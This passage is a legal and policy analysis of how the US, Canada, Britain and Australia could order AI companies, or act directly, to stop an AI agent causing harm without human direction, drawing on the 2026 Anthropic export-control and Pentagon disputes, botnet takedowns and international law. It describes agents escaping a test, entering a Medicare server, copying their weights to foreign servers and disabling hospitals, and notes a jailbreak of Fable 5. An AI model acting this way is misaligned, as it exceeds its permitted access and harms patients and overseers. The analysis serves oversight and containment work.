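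## Consider orders against the company behind the system

Emergency powers mostly help the victim, but often the quickest way to stop an agent is to give an order to the company that built or runs it. The government then doesn't have to classify the agent or decide whether software can commit sabotage, because the order applies to the company. But it does need a statute that lets it restrict the company's products, sales or contracts on security grounds.

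The United States issued orders against Anthropic twice in 2026. In March the Defense Department excluded the company from its supply chain as a security risk. In June the Commerce Department used export controls to force the company to withdraw its two newest models. Neither dispute began with an agent acting without direction, so officials still have to work out whether the same powers would help when an agent does act that way.

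### The export controls of June 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary framework for the most capable AI models. Developers could give the government confidential access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. An earlier draft had allowed up to 90 days, according to the commentary *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*. The order expressly imposed no licensing requirement.

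A week later Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of partners working on cyber defence. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* cites an Axios report that officials tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release.

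At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees in the United States, access to either model. The company could not reliably check users' nationality, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone.

On 26 June Commerce let some trusted partners, and Anthropic's foreign staff, use Mythos 5 again. Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that it says blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also refuses more harmless requests. It had also promised the government earlier access to new models and quick notice of serious jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safeguards) and patterns of misuse. That promise does not expressly cover an incident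 like the Medicare one, in which nobody was misusing the model.

The framework soon looked less voluntary. On the day Commerce relaxed the Mythos 5 controls, OpenAI announced that it would release its new models first to a small group of partners, at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the administration reportedly finalised the framework in early August but did not publish it. Outsiders therefore cannot tell which models it covers. Its coverage matters for undirected harm because OpenAI was still testing the model that entered the Medicare server, and a framework that applies only to models about to be released would not cover that model.

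### Did the order need a foreign recipient?

*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the American law firm Mayer Brown, identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that authorises interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation on foreign military intelligence that lets Commerce tell a particular company it needs a licence when an item poses an unacceptable risk of reaching military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. These notices, called "is informed" letters, take effect immediately, without public consultation. Commerce had previously used them to stop sales of advanced chips to China.

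The theory did depend on a foreign recipient. Exporting means sending something out of the United States or, under the "deemed export" rule, releasing technology to a foreign national inside the country. But Commerce had to show only a risk, not that a foreign state had used Fable 5 or tried to. That is a much lower standard than the foreign power tests in FISA or Britain's National Security Act. The letter also went well beyond the countries in the regulation by covering every foreign person in the world, which Mayer Brown considers unprecedented.

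The theory is weakest in assuming that access to a model is an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a user sends a prompt and gets an answer, but never receives the model's source code or its weights, the numbers that make it up. Commerce itself advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the export rules to remote access, which would hardly have been necessary if the rules already applied.

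Commerce could reply that foreign developers can train an imitation of a model by asking it enough questions, a technique called distillation. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) suggests another argument, that some of a model's answers are themselves controlled technology because they contain information needed to build a cyber weapon. Rozenshtein finds the legal framework plausible, while the Harvard essay calls the directive's backing "novel and uncertain". The Harvard assessment deserves more weight, because Rozenshtein wrote the day before Bloomberg published the letter, which turned out to rely on a regulation about a few countries. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, a week before Commerce lifted the controls.

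This power would have done almost nothing against the agent in the Medicare case. The model was experimental and had no customers. A letter like Anthropic's would have kept OpenAI's foreign employees away from the model while their American colleagues continued the test. Rozenshtein warns that a control on weights might even exclude some of the researchers who could fix the problem. Export law restricts who may receive a technology, but an undirected agent is dangerous because of what it does, regardless of who is using it.

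Export rules would fit better if an agent copied its own weights to a rented server abroad, since the technology would then plainly have left the country. A licence requirement might push a company to prevent this, but it would be little use once the copy was running. Export rules also exempt software that a developer has already published widely, so a letter could not restrict a model that anyone can download.

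### Two statutes about sabotage

The Pentagon dispute is the leading court test of a government applying a sabotage law to an AI company. Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare, but the Pentagon wanted a contract that allowed all lawful uses. On 24 February 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree or be designated a supply chain risk. Anthropic refused, and Hegseth designated it under two statutes at once, the first time the government had applied the label to an American company, according to R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*.

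| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they may do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" |
| What the law protects | National security systems | Information technology that federal agencies buy |
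| Ruling on Anthropic | Designation unlawful (California, 27 August 2026) | Designation lawful (Washington, 25 September 2026) |

The California case concerned the "adversary" statute. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) reads the statute as directed at covert acts and hacks, so it does not cover a supplier that openly refuses a contract term. The Pentagon first warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic produced evidence that it cannot access a model once the Pentagon has installed it. The government did not rebut this evidence and argued instead that the company might poison a future update.

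The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so its only remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic. The court held that a supplier does not become a potential adversary by asking questions or bargaining stubbornly. It also found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public statements.

A month later, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the "any person" statute by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the department "had ample support for its conclusion" that Claude presented a risk the statute covers (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). The majority thought the Secretary was responsible for balancing the risks of a new technology, according to the Civil Rights Litigation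 Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. It also accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over whether the company came within the statute's definition.

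The difference in wording explains part of the conflict, since an ordinary American supplier is obviously a "person" but calling it an "adversary" takes some argument. However, both statutes list sabotage and malicious tampering, and the two courts also differed sharply on how far to defer to the Pentagon's fears.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, objecting that the ruling gives the Secretary power over all contractors "absent any evidence of hostility or bad motive" (petition quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a technology trade association that backed Anthropic in the case, argues that the decision widens what counts as a supply chain risk. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before.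 Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not decided by mid-November. A rehearing would ordinarily cancel the panel's judgment, so officials should be careful about relying on it.

### When the risk comes from the model's own behaviour

At the hearing in May, the two judges who later formed the majority discussed the model as well as the company. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Katsas as worrying that "the model is still unpredictable" and Rao as calling it "a fundamental black box". If unpredictability is enough to satisfy the "any person" statute, the statute covers a danger that no human intends. An official could then exclude a model because its agents break into servers, without suspecting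 anyone at the company of wrongdoing.

The text makes an order against the company difficult because it requires a risk that a person may do one of the listed things. The best argument for an order relies on the words "otherwise manipulate", since a developer that retrains a model changes its design and might unintentionally make it more dangerous. But a court would probably read those words in line with the rest of the list, which describes deliberate and mostly malicious acts. Nobody has manipulated a model that gets into a forbidden server on its own.

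According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted an argument about what Anthropic's staff could do to Claude. The ruling is therefore weaker support for acting on a model's own behaviour than the judges' questions at the hearing suggest, and those questions are not part of the judgment. The California court's reading would not allow action on that basis, because it required some reason to suspect a covert act of sabotage.

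A broad reading would also make the designation almost meaningless. If every large model is a black box, every AI supplier presents the risk, and the Secretary could exclude any he or she disliked.

A designation is a narrow remedy in any case, because it removes a product from government systems but does not stop the company from running it. If OpenAI's agent had entered an American government server, the company might have lost contracts through a designation but could have kept running the experimental model in its data centre. A department that distrusts a model can buy a different one, as the California court noted, and needs no finding about sabotage to do so.

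### Three older emergency laws

The President has other powers over companies, which Congress granted for wars, sanctions and industrial shortages.

| Law | What triggers it | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act (1977) | A declared emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that "has its source in whole or substantial part outside the United States" | Blocking or regulating dealings in which foreigners have an interest |
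| Defense Production Act (1950) | A judgment that an order is "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense" | Putting government orders ahead of other customers' and directing the supply of materials, services and facilities |
| Communications Act (1934), section 706 | For radio, war or a national emergency such as a disaster; for wires, a "state or threat of war involving the United States" | Closing or taking over communications facilities |

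Suppose an American company runs a model on American servers, and an agent built on it disables American hospitals while working on a harmless task. No foreign state, customer or computer is involved.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act does not fit, because it requires a threat with a foreign source and this threat comes from inside the country. The company's foreign users or shareholders do not meet that requirement, since they have nothing to do with the danger. If their existence were enough, the requirement would exclude hardly any large company. Government lawyers might still point to them, and courts rarely second-guess a President's declaration of an emergency. The Act also bars controls on "informational materials", which may include a model's output. According to the Harvard essay, this is one reason the Act was an even shakier basis than export law for the order against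 Fable 5.

The Act works better when the operator hasn't been traced. Its trigger depends on where a threat comes from, so servers abroad could satisfy it even if nobody knows who rented them. The President might then forbid American companies to provide services to the foreign company hosting the servers. Sanctions on Russia already restrict certain cloud services.

The Defense Production Act requires neither a foreign link nor a hostile actor. Its definition of national defence includes homeland security and "critical infrastructure protection and restoration", which fits a hospital network in trouble quite well. But Congress designed the Act to get things made and delivered. The government could use it to make a developer put the hospitals' recovery ahead of its paying customers. Ordering the developer to switch a model off would be a strange use of it. The best legal argument for such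 an order would be that the power to allocate facilities lets the President assign the company's computers to other work, but a court might well see that as a pretext.

The Act may be more practical as a way to get information. In 2023 President Biden used it in an executive order that required developers of the largest models to report on their training and safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A similar requirement could help investigators obtain an agent's logs. Most of the Act's powers lapse unless Congress renews them, so officials need to check that they are in force.

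In February 2026 Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act for the opposite purpose, to make Anthropic supply Claude without its restrictions. The California court noted the contradiction. Invoking the Act would have treated the company as essential to national security, but only days later the government called it a threat.

Section 706 sets different triggers for the President's powers over radio and wire communication. The radio power applies in a "state of public peril or disaster", whoever caused it. But data centres communicate mainly through cables, and the President can close facilities for wire communication only in a war or under a threat of war, neither of which describes a research agent that has gone astray. It is also uncertain whether a server counts as a communications facility under a 1934 law. The radio power might extend to mobile phone masts, but closing those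 would cut off ambulances as well as the agent.

### A fast route that depends on the company

The great advantage of acting against the company is speed. Anthropic obeyed the June letter the same evening, before any court had considered whether Commerce had authority to send it. A firm with a valuable business and government customers has strong reasons to comply before it contests an order. If the company cooperates, the government may not need legal authority, because a phone call could be enough to stop a test.

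The June order was also very blunt. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, notes that the two models were offline worldwide for 18 days, and argues that the United States lacks both a trusted process for evaluating such risks and proportionate remedies. The outage affected foreign users who had no part in the dispute. After an attack on hospitals in Australia, Canada or Britain, the government there might have to ask Washington to act against an American developer.

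Because the government does not have to prove anything about an agent, it can also use these powers for unrelated purposes. The California court concluded that officials had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for criticising them. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* reports speculation that the June order singled the company out for similar reasons. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to control other models with comparable hacking abilities. That suggests a similar motive but doesn't establish one, because Amazon's report was about Fable 5 and, as far as is publicly known, nobody had sent officials a similar report about its rivals.

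Procedural rules can limit this kind of abuse. The "adversary" statute requires the Secretary to find that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and Pentagon regulations require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. The California court found no sign that the department had seriously considered alternatives. The assessment had come from the official negotiating the contract with Anthropic. The June letter had no comparable safeguards, which makes export control law more worrying than the "adversary" statute.

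The federal government has also had little practice with emergencies in which an AI system acts without direction. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil et al., 2024) examined the government's readiness for three scenarios: a powerful system escapes human control, a foreign actor steals a model's weights, or users bypass a public model's safeguards to develop biological weapons. It identified gaps in the government's ability to detect and respond to such threats. The Fable 5 episode resembles the third scenario, except that it involved hacking rather than biological weapons. It was poor preparation for a loss of control, because an order that stops people from using a model does not stop an agent that has already left its developer's computers.

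In the Medicare case, the government would have known which company to order, but none of these American laws clearly authorises the most useful order, which is to stop the test and preserve the logs. In the gym case, orders against the company would be grossly disproportionate. In the untraced-operator case, the government has nobody to send an order to. If investigators identify the model and it runs through a developer's service, the developer may be able to close the account. But if somebody downloaded the model and is running it on a rented server abroad, its developer cannot switch it off, even if the government orders it to.

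## Decide whether the state may disable the system, at home or abroad

When no company can switch an agent off, a government may want to do it itself. It then needs legal authority to enter somebody else's computer. The hospital in the untraced-operator case can give permission for its own machines, but not for the rented server the agent is working from. If that server is abroad, the government must also consider the host country's rights under international law.

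### Threat reduction measures in Canada

Since 2015 CSIS has been able to act against threats as well as investigate them. Section 12.1 of the CSIS Act allows it to take "measures" inside or outside Canada if it has reasonable grounds to believe that a particular activity is a threat to the country's security. CSIS's *Operations and analysis* describes three types of measure. Messaging is meant to influence someone's behaviour, leveraging gives a third party information it can act on, and interference directly hampers whoever is behind the threat. CSIS took 16 measures in 2025, only one under a warrant.

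CSIS needs a judge's warrant for any measure that would limit a right in the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms or otherwise break Canadian law. Deleting an agent from a private server without permission would be mischief to data, so it would require a warrant. Warning the hosting company often would not, and the company could then close the account under its own contract. NSIRA (2023), which reviews Canada's intelligence agencies, examined similar measures, in which CSIS gave information to outsiders who could reduce the threat themselves.

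Every measure depends on the definition of a threat in section 2 of the Act, so it matters here too whether "sabotage" requires a human who intended the harm. CSIS must also have reasonable grounds to *believe* a threat exists before it acts, which is a higher standard than the suspicion required to investigate.

An unexplained attack on a hospital can justify suspicion, but it supports a belief less strongly. CSIS might therefore be able to watch the agent for weeks before gaining the legal power to stop it. If investigators then learned that somebody had rented the server for a harmless job and forgotten about it, CSIS might lose both powers.

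A missing operator is less of a problem, because the statute refers to an "activity" and doesn't require CSIS to name anyone. CSIS must also consult other departments that might be able to deal with the threat, and consider the foreseeable effects on third parties, such as other customers with data on the same server.

### Warrants for MI5 and the Australian police

British law is more permissive. Under the Intelligence Services Act 1994, a minister can issue a warrant for interference with property if the interference is proportionate and necessary to help MI5 carry out any of its functions. Most hacking to obtain information now falls under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, but the older warrant remains available when the purpose is to disable something. MI5's main function is to protect national security in general, so a minister could probably approve disabling a sufficiently dangerous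 agent without finding that anyone meant harm. The minister must also consider whether there is another reasonable way to achieve the same result.

In Australia, disabling the system would be a job for the police. Since 2021 the Surveillance Devices Act 2004 has let a judge or tribunal member issue a data disruption warrant, under which federal police can add, copy, delete or alter data to frustrate a crime. The applicant must reasonably suspect a serious offence. Police could meet that test while the attack on the hospital was unexplained, but not once they knew nobody had committed one.

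### What the American botnet orders rested on

A botnet is a network of infected computers that somebody controls remotely, usually without the owners' knowledge. American courts have let officials act on the software in botnets across thousands of machines. These cases are the nearest precedent for disabling an AI agent that has spread.

Geography used to be a serious obstacle because a federal judge could generally authorise searches only in one district. The Justice Department complained in 2013 that a large botnet might require simultaneous warrants in all 94. The Congressional Research Service's *Disrupting Botnets* (2024) explains that a 2016 amendment to Rule 41, which governs federal search warrants, lets one judge authorise remote searches and seizures in many districts at once. For such a warrant, officials must be investigating the federal computer damage offence, section 1030(a)(5)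 of the criminal code, and the damaged computers must be in at least five districts.

| Target | What officials did | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|
| Gameover Zeus, 2014 | Had internet registries block and redirect the addresses that controlled the botnet | Civil injunctions against fraud and unlawful interception |
| Kelihos, 2017 | Rerouted infected computers to a server that the FBI controlled | Warrants under the amended Rule 41 |
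| A botnet's control address, 2018 | Seized the address | A warrant under criminal forfeiture law |
| Microsoft Exchange servers, 2021 | Copied and deleted hackers' software from victims' servers | A warrant under the amended Rule 41 |
| Cyclops Blink, 2022 | Removed malicious software from the devices that controlled the botnet | A warrant under the amended Rule 41 |

The Exchange operation is the most useful of these for an official facing an AI agent. Hackers had broken into email servers and left web shells, small programs that gave them remote access. The FBI told the court that most of the remaining victims were unlikely to remove the programs themselves. The warrant, published with the Justice Department's *Motion to Partially Unseal Search Warrant and Related Documents* (2021), let the FBI delete the web shells from servers whose owners had done nothing wrong. It also let the FBI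 wait up to 30 days before telling the owners, but did not let it otherwise change how the servers worked.

The prosecutors treated the software as something to seize, as evidence or an instrument of crime. A court therefore doesn't have to decide whether an AI agent is a person before ordering its deletion. But each order depended on somebody's wrongdoing, and the computer damage offence requires either intentional damage or intentional unauthorised access. The 2016 amendment settled which court hears the application but did not relax this requirement. According to the Justice Department's *Ensuring Botnets Are Not Too Big to Investigate*, it also left the law on probable cause unchanged.

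Officials don't have to name the wrongdoer to disable a system. The Justice Department's *Sality Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown* describes a 2026 operation against a botnet that had been running since 2003, and refers only to "the Sality operator". Cybersecurity Dive reports that in March 2026 American investigators seized rented virtual servers that powered four other botnets. Seizing rented servers is close to what officials would want to do in the untraced-operator case.

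If the agent's server were in the United States, a judge could probably approve a warrant in the first few days, when a deliberate attack was still a likely explanation. An agent on a single rented server would not meet the five-district test, but an ordinary warrant would be enough. If nobody knew where the server was, officials might be able to use another part of the 2016 amendment. The Congressional Research Service's *Digital Searches and Seizures* explains that this part lets them apply for remote access to a device whose location is unknown. An agent that keeps copying itself is harder to deal with, because the Fourth Amendment requires a warrant to describe specifically the place to be searched and the things to be seized. Prosecutors could list known copies but might have to return to court for new ones.

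If a developer then explained that the agent had escaped from a test, there might no longer be probable cause to believe that anyone had committed the offence. The injunction statutes cover fraud and unlawful interception, but an agent that shuts down a hospital while looking for computing power may commit neither.

### Seizing the thing itself

Civil forfeiture is an action *in rem*, against the property itself, so it requires neither a conviction nor an identified offender. In *The Palmyra* (1827), a case about a ship accused of piracy, the US Supreme Court held that forfeiture did not depend on convicting anyone, because the offence attached primarily to the thing. US federal law now allows civil forfeiture of property used to commit computer crimes. Australia's Proceeds of Crime Act 2002 lets a court order forfeiture without finding that a particular person committed an offence.

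Under these laws, a court can seize a server without knowing who rented it, but it must still conclude that somebody used it, or meant to use it, illegally.

English law also once allowed forfeiture without a crime. A cart, horse or other object that caused a person's death was called a deodand, and its owner forfeited it or its value to the Crown even if the death was an accident. Parliament abolished deodands in 1846, after juries in railway death cases began to set high values on locomotives. The deodand is a precedent for seizing a thing because of the harm it did, but it is a poor model for an emergency power because it applied only after a death and served to collect payment rather than stop the danger.

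Forfeiture is also slow, and officials may not need to own the hardware. A hosting company that rented out the server in good faith has a strong claim to get it back. A search warrant is usually more useful if it lets police copy the agent as evidence and shut down that one server.

### The signals agencies' statutes, word for word

Governments usually give the job of acting against computers abroad to their signals intelligence agencies: ASD in Australia, the Communications Security Establishment (CSE) in Canada and GCHQ in Britain. Britain also has the Secret Intelligence Service (MI6), which works mainly overseas. The table sets out the words in each statute that determine whether the agency's target must be a human, company or state.

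| Power | Decisive words | Needs such a target? |
|---|---|---|
| ASD: disrupt cybercrime | "undertaken by people or organisations outside Australia" | Yes |
| ASD: advise and assist | "the security and integrity of information" | No |
| CSE: active cyber operations | "a foreign individual, state, organization or terrorist group" | Yes |
| CSE: defensive cyber operations | "to help protect" government and designated systems | No |
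| MI6: all functions | "the actions or intentions of persons outside the British Islands" | Yes |
| GCHQ: interfere with equipment | "in the interests of national security" | No |

Australia's *Intelligence Services Act 2001* has the narrowest wording for disruption. It lets the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) disrupt only cybercrime by people or organisations outside Australia. The Act defines cybercrime as activities that involve committing a serious crime, meaning conduct that Australian law would punish with more than 12 months in prison. OpenAI, which ran the agent in the Medicare case, is an organisation outside Australia, but on the published evidence nobody there had the state of mind required for an offence. ASD therefore could not have used this power even if the agent had still been active.

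In the untraced-operator case, ASD could argue at first that a foreign criminal was probably responsible. The Act sets no explicit standard of proof for this function, but ASD may do only what is necessary for its functions, and disrupting an accident is not one of them. ASD's power to advise and assist does not depend on who or what is behind an attack, so ASD can help a hospital secure its network as long as it works only on systems whose owners agree.

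Canada's *Communications Security Establishment Act* (2019) shows the difference between defence and disruption most clearly. Active operations must target the "capabilities, intentions or activities" of a foreign individual, state, organisation or terrorist group. The provision on defensive operations lists only the systems to protect. If an AI agent on a foreign server threatened a Canadian government network, CSE could therefore disable it without deciding whether anyone sent it.

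A defensive operation can do almost everything an active one can. Both kinds of authorisation may cover breaking into foreign systems and "modifying, disrupting, deleting or intercepting anything" there. In both cases, the defence minister must have reasonable grounds to believe that the operation is proportionate and that nothing else could reasonably achieve its objective. CSE must not cause death or bodily harm, intentionally or by criminal negligence. The defence minister needs the foreign minister's agreement for an active operation, but only has to consult the foreign minister about a defensive one.

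CSE can defend a hospital only if the minister has designated its network, or a class of networks that includes it, as important to the government. The minister can do this by order, so a government that expects such attacks could make the designation in advance. CSE also may not direct an operation at a Canadian, at anyone in Canada or at infrastructure in Canada. When nobody can find the operator, officials can't rule out that a Canadian rented the foreign server. An operation against an abandoned program is arguably not directed at the person who abandoned it, but no court seems to have ruled on this.

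CSE may also isolate "malicious software" on a Canadian network that it helps to protect, and prevent that software from doing harm. The Act doesn't define the phrase, which could cover a runaway research agent if "malicious" describes what software does, but not if it describes what somebody wanted the software to do. The purpose of the provision favours the first reading, since a network needs the same protection whether or not anyone intended the harm.

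Communications Security Establishment Canada (CSE) still focuses its planning on hostile users of AI. Its AI strategy lists autonomous malware among the threats from state and non-state actors. The strategy also covers problems AI can cause "outside of adversarial hands", but its examples are mostly about CSE's own systems, such as staff relying on inaccurate output.

The British statute lets GCHQ "interfere with" equipment in the interests of national security, without specifying an actor. Parliament referred to persons outside the British Islands only in the separate ground of economic well-being, so a lawyer can argue with some confidence that GCHQ may act against an undirected agent that threatens national security. The argument is weaker for MI6 because both its functions relate to the actions or intentions of persons abroad.

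A section 7 authorisation from a minister protects GCHQ staff from liability in Britain for acts abroad. It also covers some acts on a machine in Britain that they believe is overseas. If they find out that it is in Britain, the protection continues until the end of the fifth working day after the discovery. This would be useful against an agent that moves between hosts.

In the United States, the armed forces are largely responsible for this work. Title 10 of the U.S. Code, section 394, lets the defence secretary conduct authorised cyber operations to defend the country, "including" in response to malicious activity by a foreign power. The word "including" means the section could also cover other dangers. A separate provision in the 2019 defence act is narrower, authorising action against campaigns by Russia, China, North Korea or Iran.

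An official who can choose between powers should therefore look first at those defined by what the agency protects. In Canada and Australia, a power defined by whom the agency may disrupt will probably not apply once investigators conclude that nobody directed the agent.

### When another state is responsible for an agent

A domestic statute cannot make an operation lawful in the country where the server is. Authorisations for Canada's Communications Security Establishment (CSE) apply "despite" any foreign law, but that protects its staff only in Canadian courts. A domestic authorisation also does not excuse a breach of international law. CKOM reports that Canada's intelligence review agency wants CSE to spell out how its cyber operations comply with international law.

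The rules on state responsibility come mainly from custom, which the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out in articles in 2001. A state is responsible for what its own organs do, and for what private people do on its instructions or under its direction or control. The International Court of Justice set a high standard for control in *Nicaragua v United States* (1986). The United States had financed, trained and equipped the Contra rebels, but the court did not attribute the rebels' abuses to the United States because it had not had effective control of the operations in which they took place.

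Under that standard, an intrusion by a private company's runaway agent is not an act of the company's home state. Regulating or funding an AI developer does not amount to directing an intrusion that the developer didn't know about. The state could still become responsible later if it adopted the intrusion as its own, for example by ordering the company to keep the access open.

If an army or intelligence service runs the agent, the state can be responsible even if no officer wanted the harm. A state remains responsible when its organs exceed their instructions, and the general rules of state responsibility don't require fault unless the particular obligation does. A military agent that strayed from an exercise into a foreign hospital would be undirected in the ordinary sense, but deploying it would still be the state's conduct.

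In *When AI Agents Attack*, a July study for the think tank Carnegie Europe, Csernatoni and Pawlak (2026) argue that existing frameworks assume humans whose intent and direction investigators can connect to a state. They think responsibility would be much harder to determine if an agent chose its own targets or escalated beyond its instructions. They accept that states remain responsible for the operations they deploy. The difficulty therefore seems to be mostly about evidence when a state runs the agent itself, but for private agents the requirement of state direction is itself a problem, because there may be no such direction to find.

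Their example of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that appeared in January 2026, illustrates the problem of evidence. It gained more than 1.5 million agent accounts within days, with about 17,000 human operators behind them. An investigator who traced an act to one account would still have needed to learn which operator controlled it and whether that person had asked for the act.

Csernatoni and Pawlak's main conclusion is that the European Union's AI and cyber security laws do not fit AI agents, because they were designed for human operators and static software and do too little to address what agents do after deployment. They recommend continuous monitoring, records of agents' actions, incident reporting and ways to suspend a system whose behaviour changes. They also want oversight to cover the legal authority for cutting "hostile actors" off from computing, hosting and payment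 services. Intervening at those services is sensible, but a law that copied the phrase "hostile actors" would not cover an agent with no hostile actor behind it.

### A host state's duty to stop harm from its territory

A state can be responsible for failing to prevent harm that it did not cause. The *Corfu Channel* case (1949) arose after two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters and more than 40 sailors died. The International Court of Justice never established who had laid the mines. It held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about them and failed to warn the ships. The court said that no state may knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to the rights of other states.

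This duty, often called due diligence, doesn't depend on finding the operator, so it suits cases where the operator hasn't been traced. But it applies only if the host state knows about the harm. A government seldom knows what every rented server on its territory is doing, so the victim's first message matters legally as well as practically, because a host that has received good evidence can no longer claim ignorance. The host must then do what it reasonably can, but it doesn't have to succeed.

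Governments disagree about whether they have a duty to act against harmful cyber activity from their territory. France, Germany and the Netherlands accept that they do. Britain said in 2021 that there was not yet enough state practice to establish a specific rule. The disagreement matters in practice for Britain because, if a host state has no duty to act, its refusal to stop an agent is not a wrong to which Britain can respond.

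It is also uncertain whether an accident by a private machine counts as an act "contrary to the rights" of another state. Serious harm to hospitals should probably count whatever its cause, because *Corfu Channel* concerned what Albania knew and failed to do. But somebody had deliberately laid the mines in that case, so its reasoning may not extend to accidents.

### Countermeasures and self-defence need a wrongdoer

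Before looking for a justification, officials should ask whether deleting the agent would break international law. Britain holds that international law has no separate rule against violating sovereignty in cyberspace, only a ban on coercive intervention in another state's affairs. Deleting one program from a private server would hardly be coercive. France takes a much stricter view of unauthorised entry into its systems. A British lawyer might therefore approve an operation that the host state considers unlawful, which is a good reason to prepare a justification anyway.

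A state may respond to another state's breach with countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful acts meant to make that state comply. They must be proportionate and must not involve force. The injured state must normally ask the other to comply first, though it can skip this step when it needs to act urgently to protect its rights. Countermeasures are available only against a state that has committed a wrong. If the agent belongs to nobody, that state could only be the one hosting it, for failing in its duty to stop the harm, and a host that is doing its best has not breached that duty.

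Self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter requires an armed attack. Disruption that kills many patients might be serious enough to qualify, but intention also matters. In the *Oil Platforms* case (2003), the United States claimed self-defence, citing missile and mine damage to ships in the Gulf. The International Court of Justice considered whether Iran had aimed the attacks at the United States, and found no proof that one of the mines had been laid with the specific intention of harming American ships. Under such a test, a research agent that disabled a hospital while looking for data would not have carried out an armed attack.

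Some states, including all four in this comparison, have claimed a right to use force against armed groups in a country that is unwilling or unable to stop them. They used this claim to justify force against Islamic State in Syria. The claim is controversial, and it depends on an attack by a group of people.

### Necessity

Necessity excuses a state that breaks an obligation to escape a grave danger. Apart from the host's consent, it is the only one of these grounds that needs no wrongdoer, because it concerns the danger to the state that acts and not the conduct of the state whose rights it overrides. (A related plea, distress, also requires no wrongdoer, but it protects people such as a captain who enters a foreign port to save the crew.)

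The International Law Commission's classic example of necessity is the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian tanker that ran aground off Cornwall in March 1967, outside British territorial waters, and began to leak crude oil. After salvage attempts failed, British aircraft bombed the wreck to burn off the oil. No state had wronged Britain, and none protested. The case compares well with that of an abandoned AI agent, except that the ship was in international waters, whereas a server abroad is in another country's territory.

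The conditions are strict. All of the following must be true:

- the act protects an essential interest of the state against a grave and imminent danger
- it is the only way to do so
- it does not seriously damage an essential interest of the other state or of the international community
- the state that acts did not contribute to the situation
- the obligation it breaks does not itself rule out the plea

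Necessity cannot excuse aggression or the breach of another fundamental rule. The state may also owe compensation for the damage it causes, and it must start complying again when the danger ends.

States that plead necessity usually lose. In the *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros* case (1997), Hungary had abandoned its part of a dam project on the Danube because it feared environmental damage. The International Court of Justice accepted that the environment could be an essential interest but rejected the plea because the dangers were too uncertain and distant, Hungary had other ways to deal with them, and it had helped bring about the situation.

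For an AI agent, the "only way" condition is likely to be the hardest to meet. If hospitals can disconnect from the internet or block the agent's traffic and still treat patients safely, the government has another way to protect them, even if it is costly or inconvenient. The plea is stronger if disconnecting would itself endanger patients, or if the agent keeps finding new routes into the network.

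### From the first request to unilateral action

Suppose the agent has disabled hospitals across a large region, and investigators have traced it to a rented server in another country. The government should first ask the hosting company to suspend the customer renting the server. Anyone can report abuse to the company, and it can usually suspend a customer who breaks its terms. If the company agrees, nobody has to classify the agent.

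If the company doesn't answer, police can contact the host state through the 24/7 network under the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, to which all four countries belong. They can ask the host's police to preserve the server's data and to seize or disconnect the machine. The host's officers need authority under their own law, which in many countries requires a suspected crime. The request should therefore present the evidence of a possible attack without claiming more certainty than investigators have. It should also describe the danger to patients, in case the host has an emergency power that doesn't require an offender.

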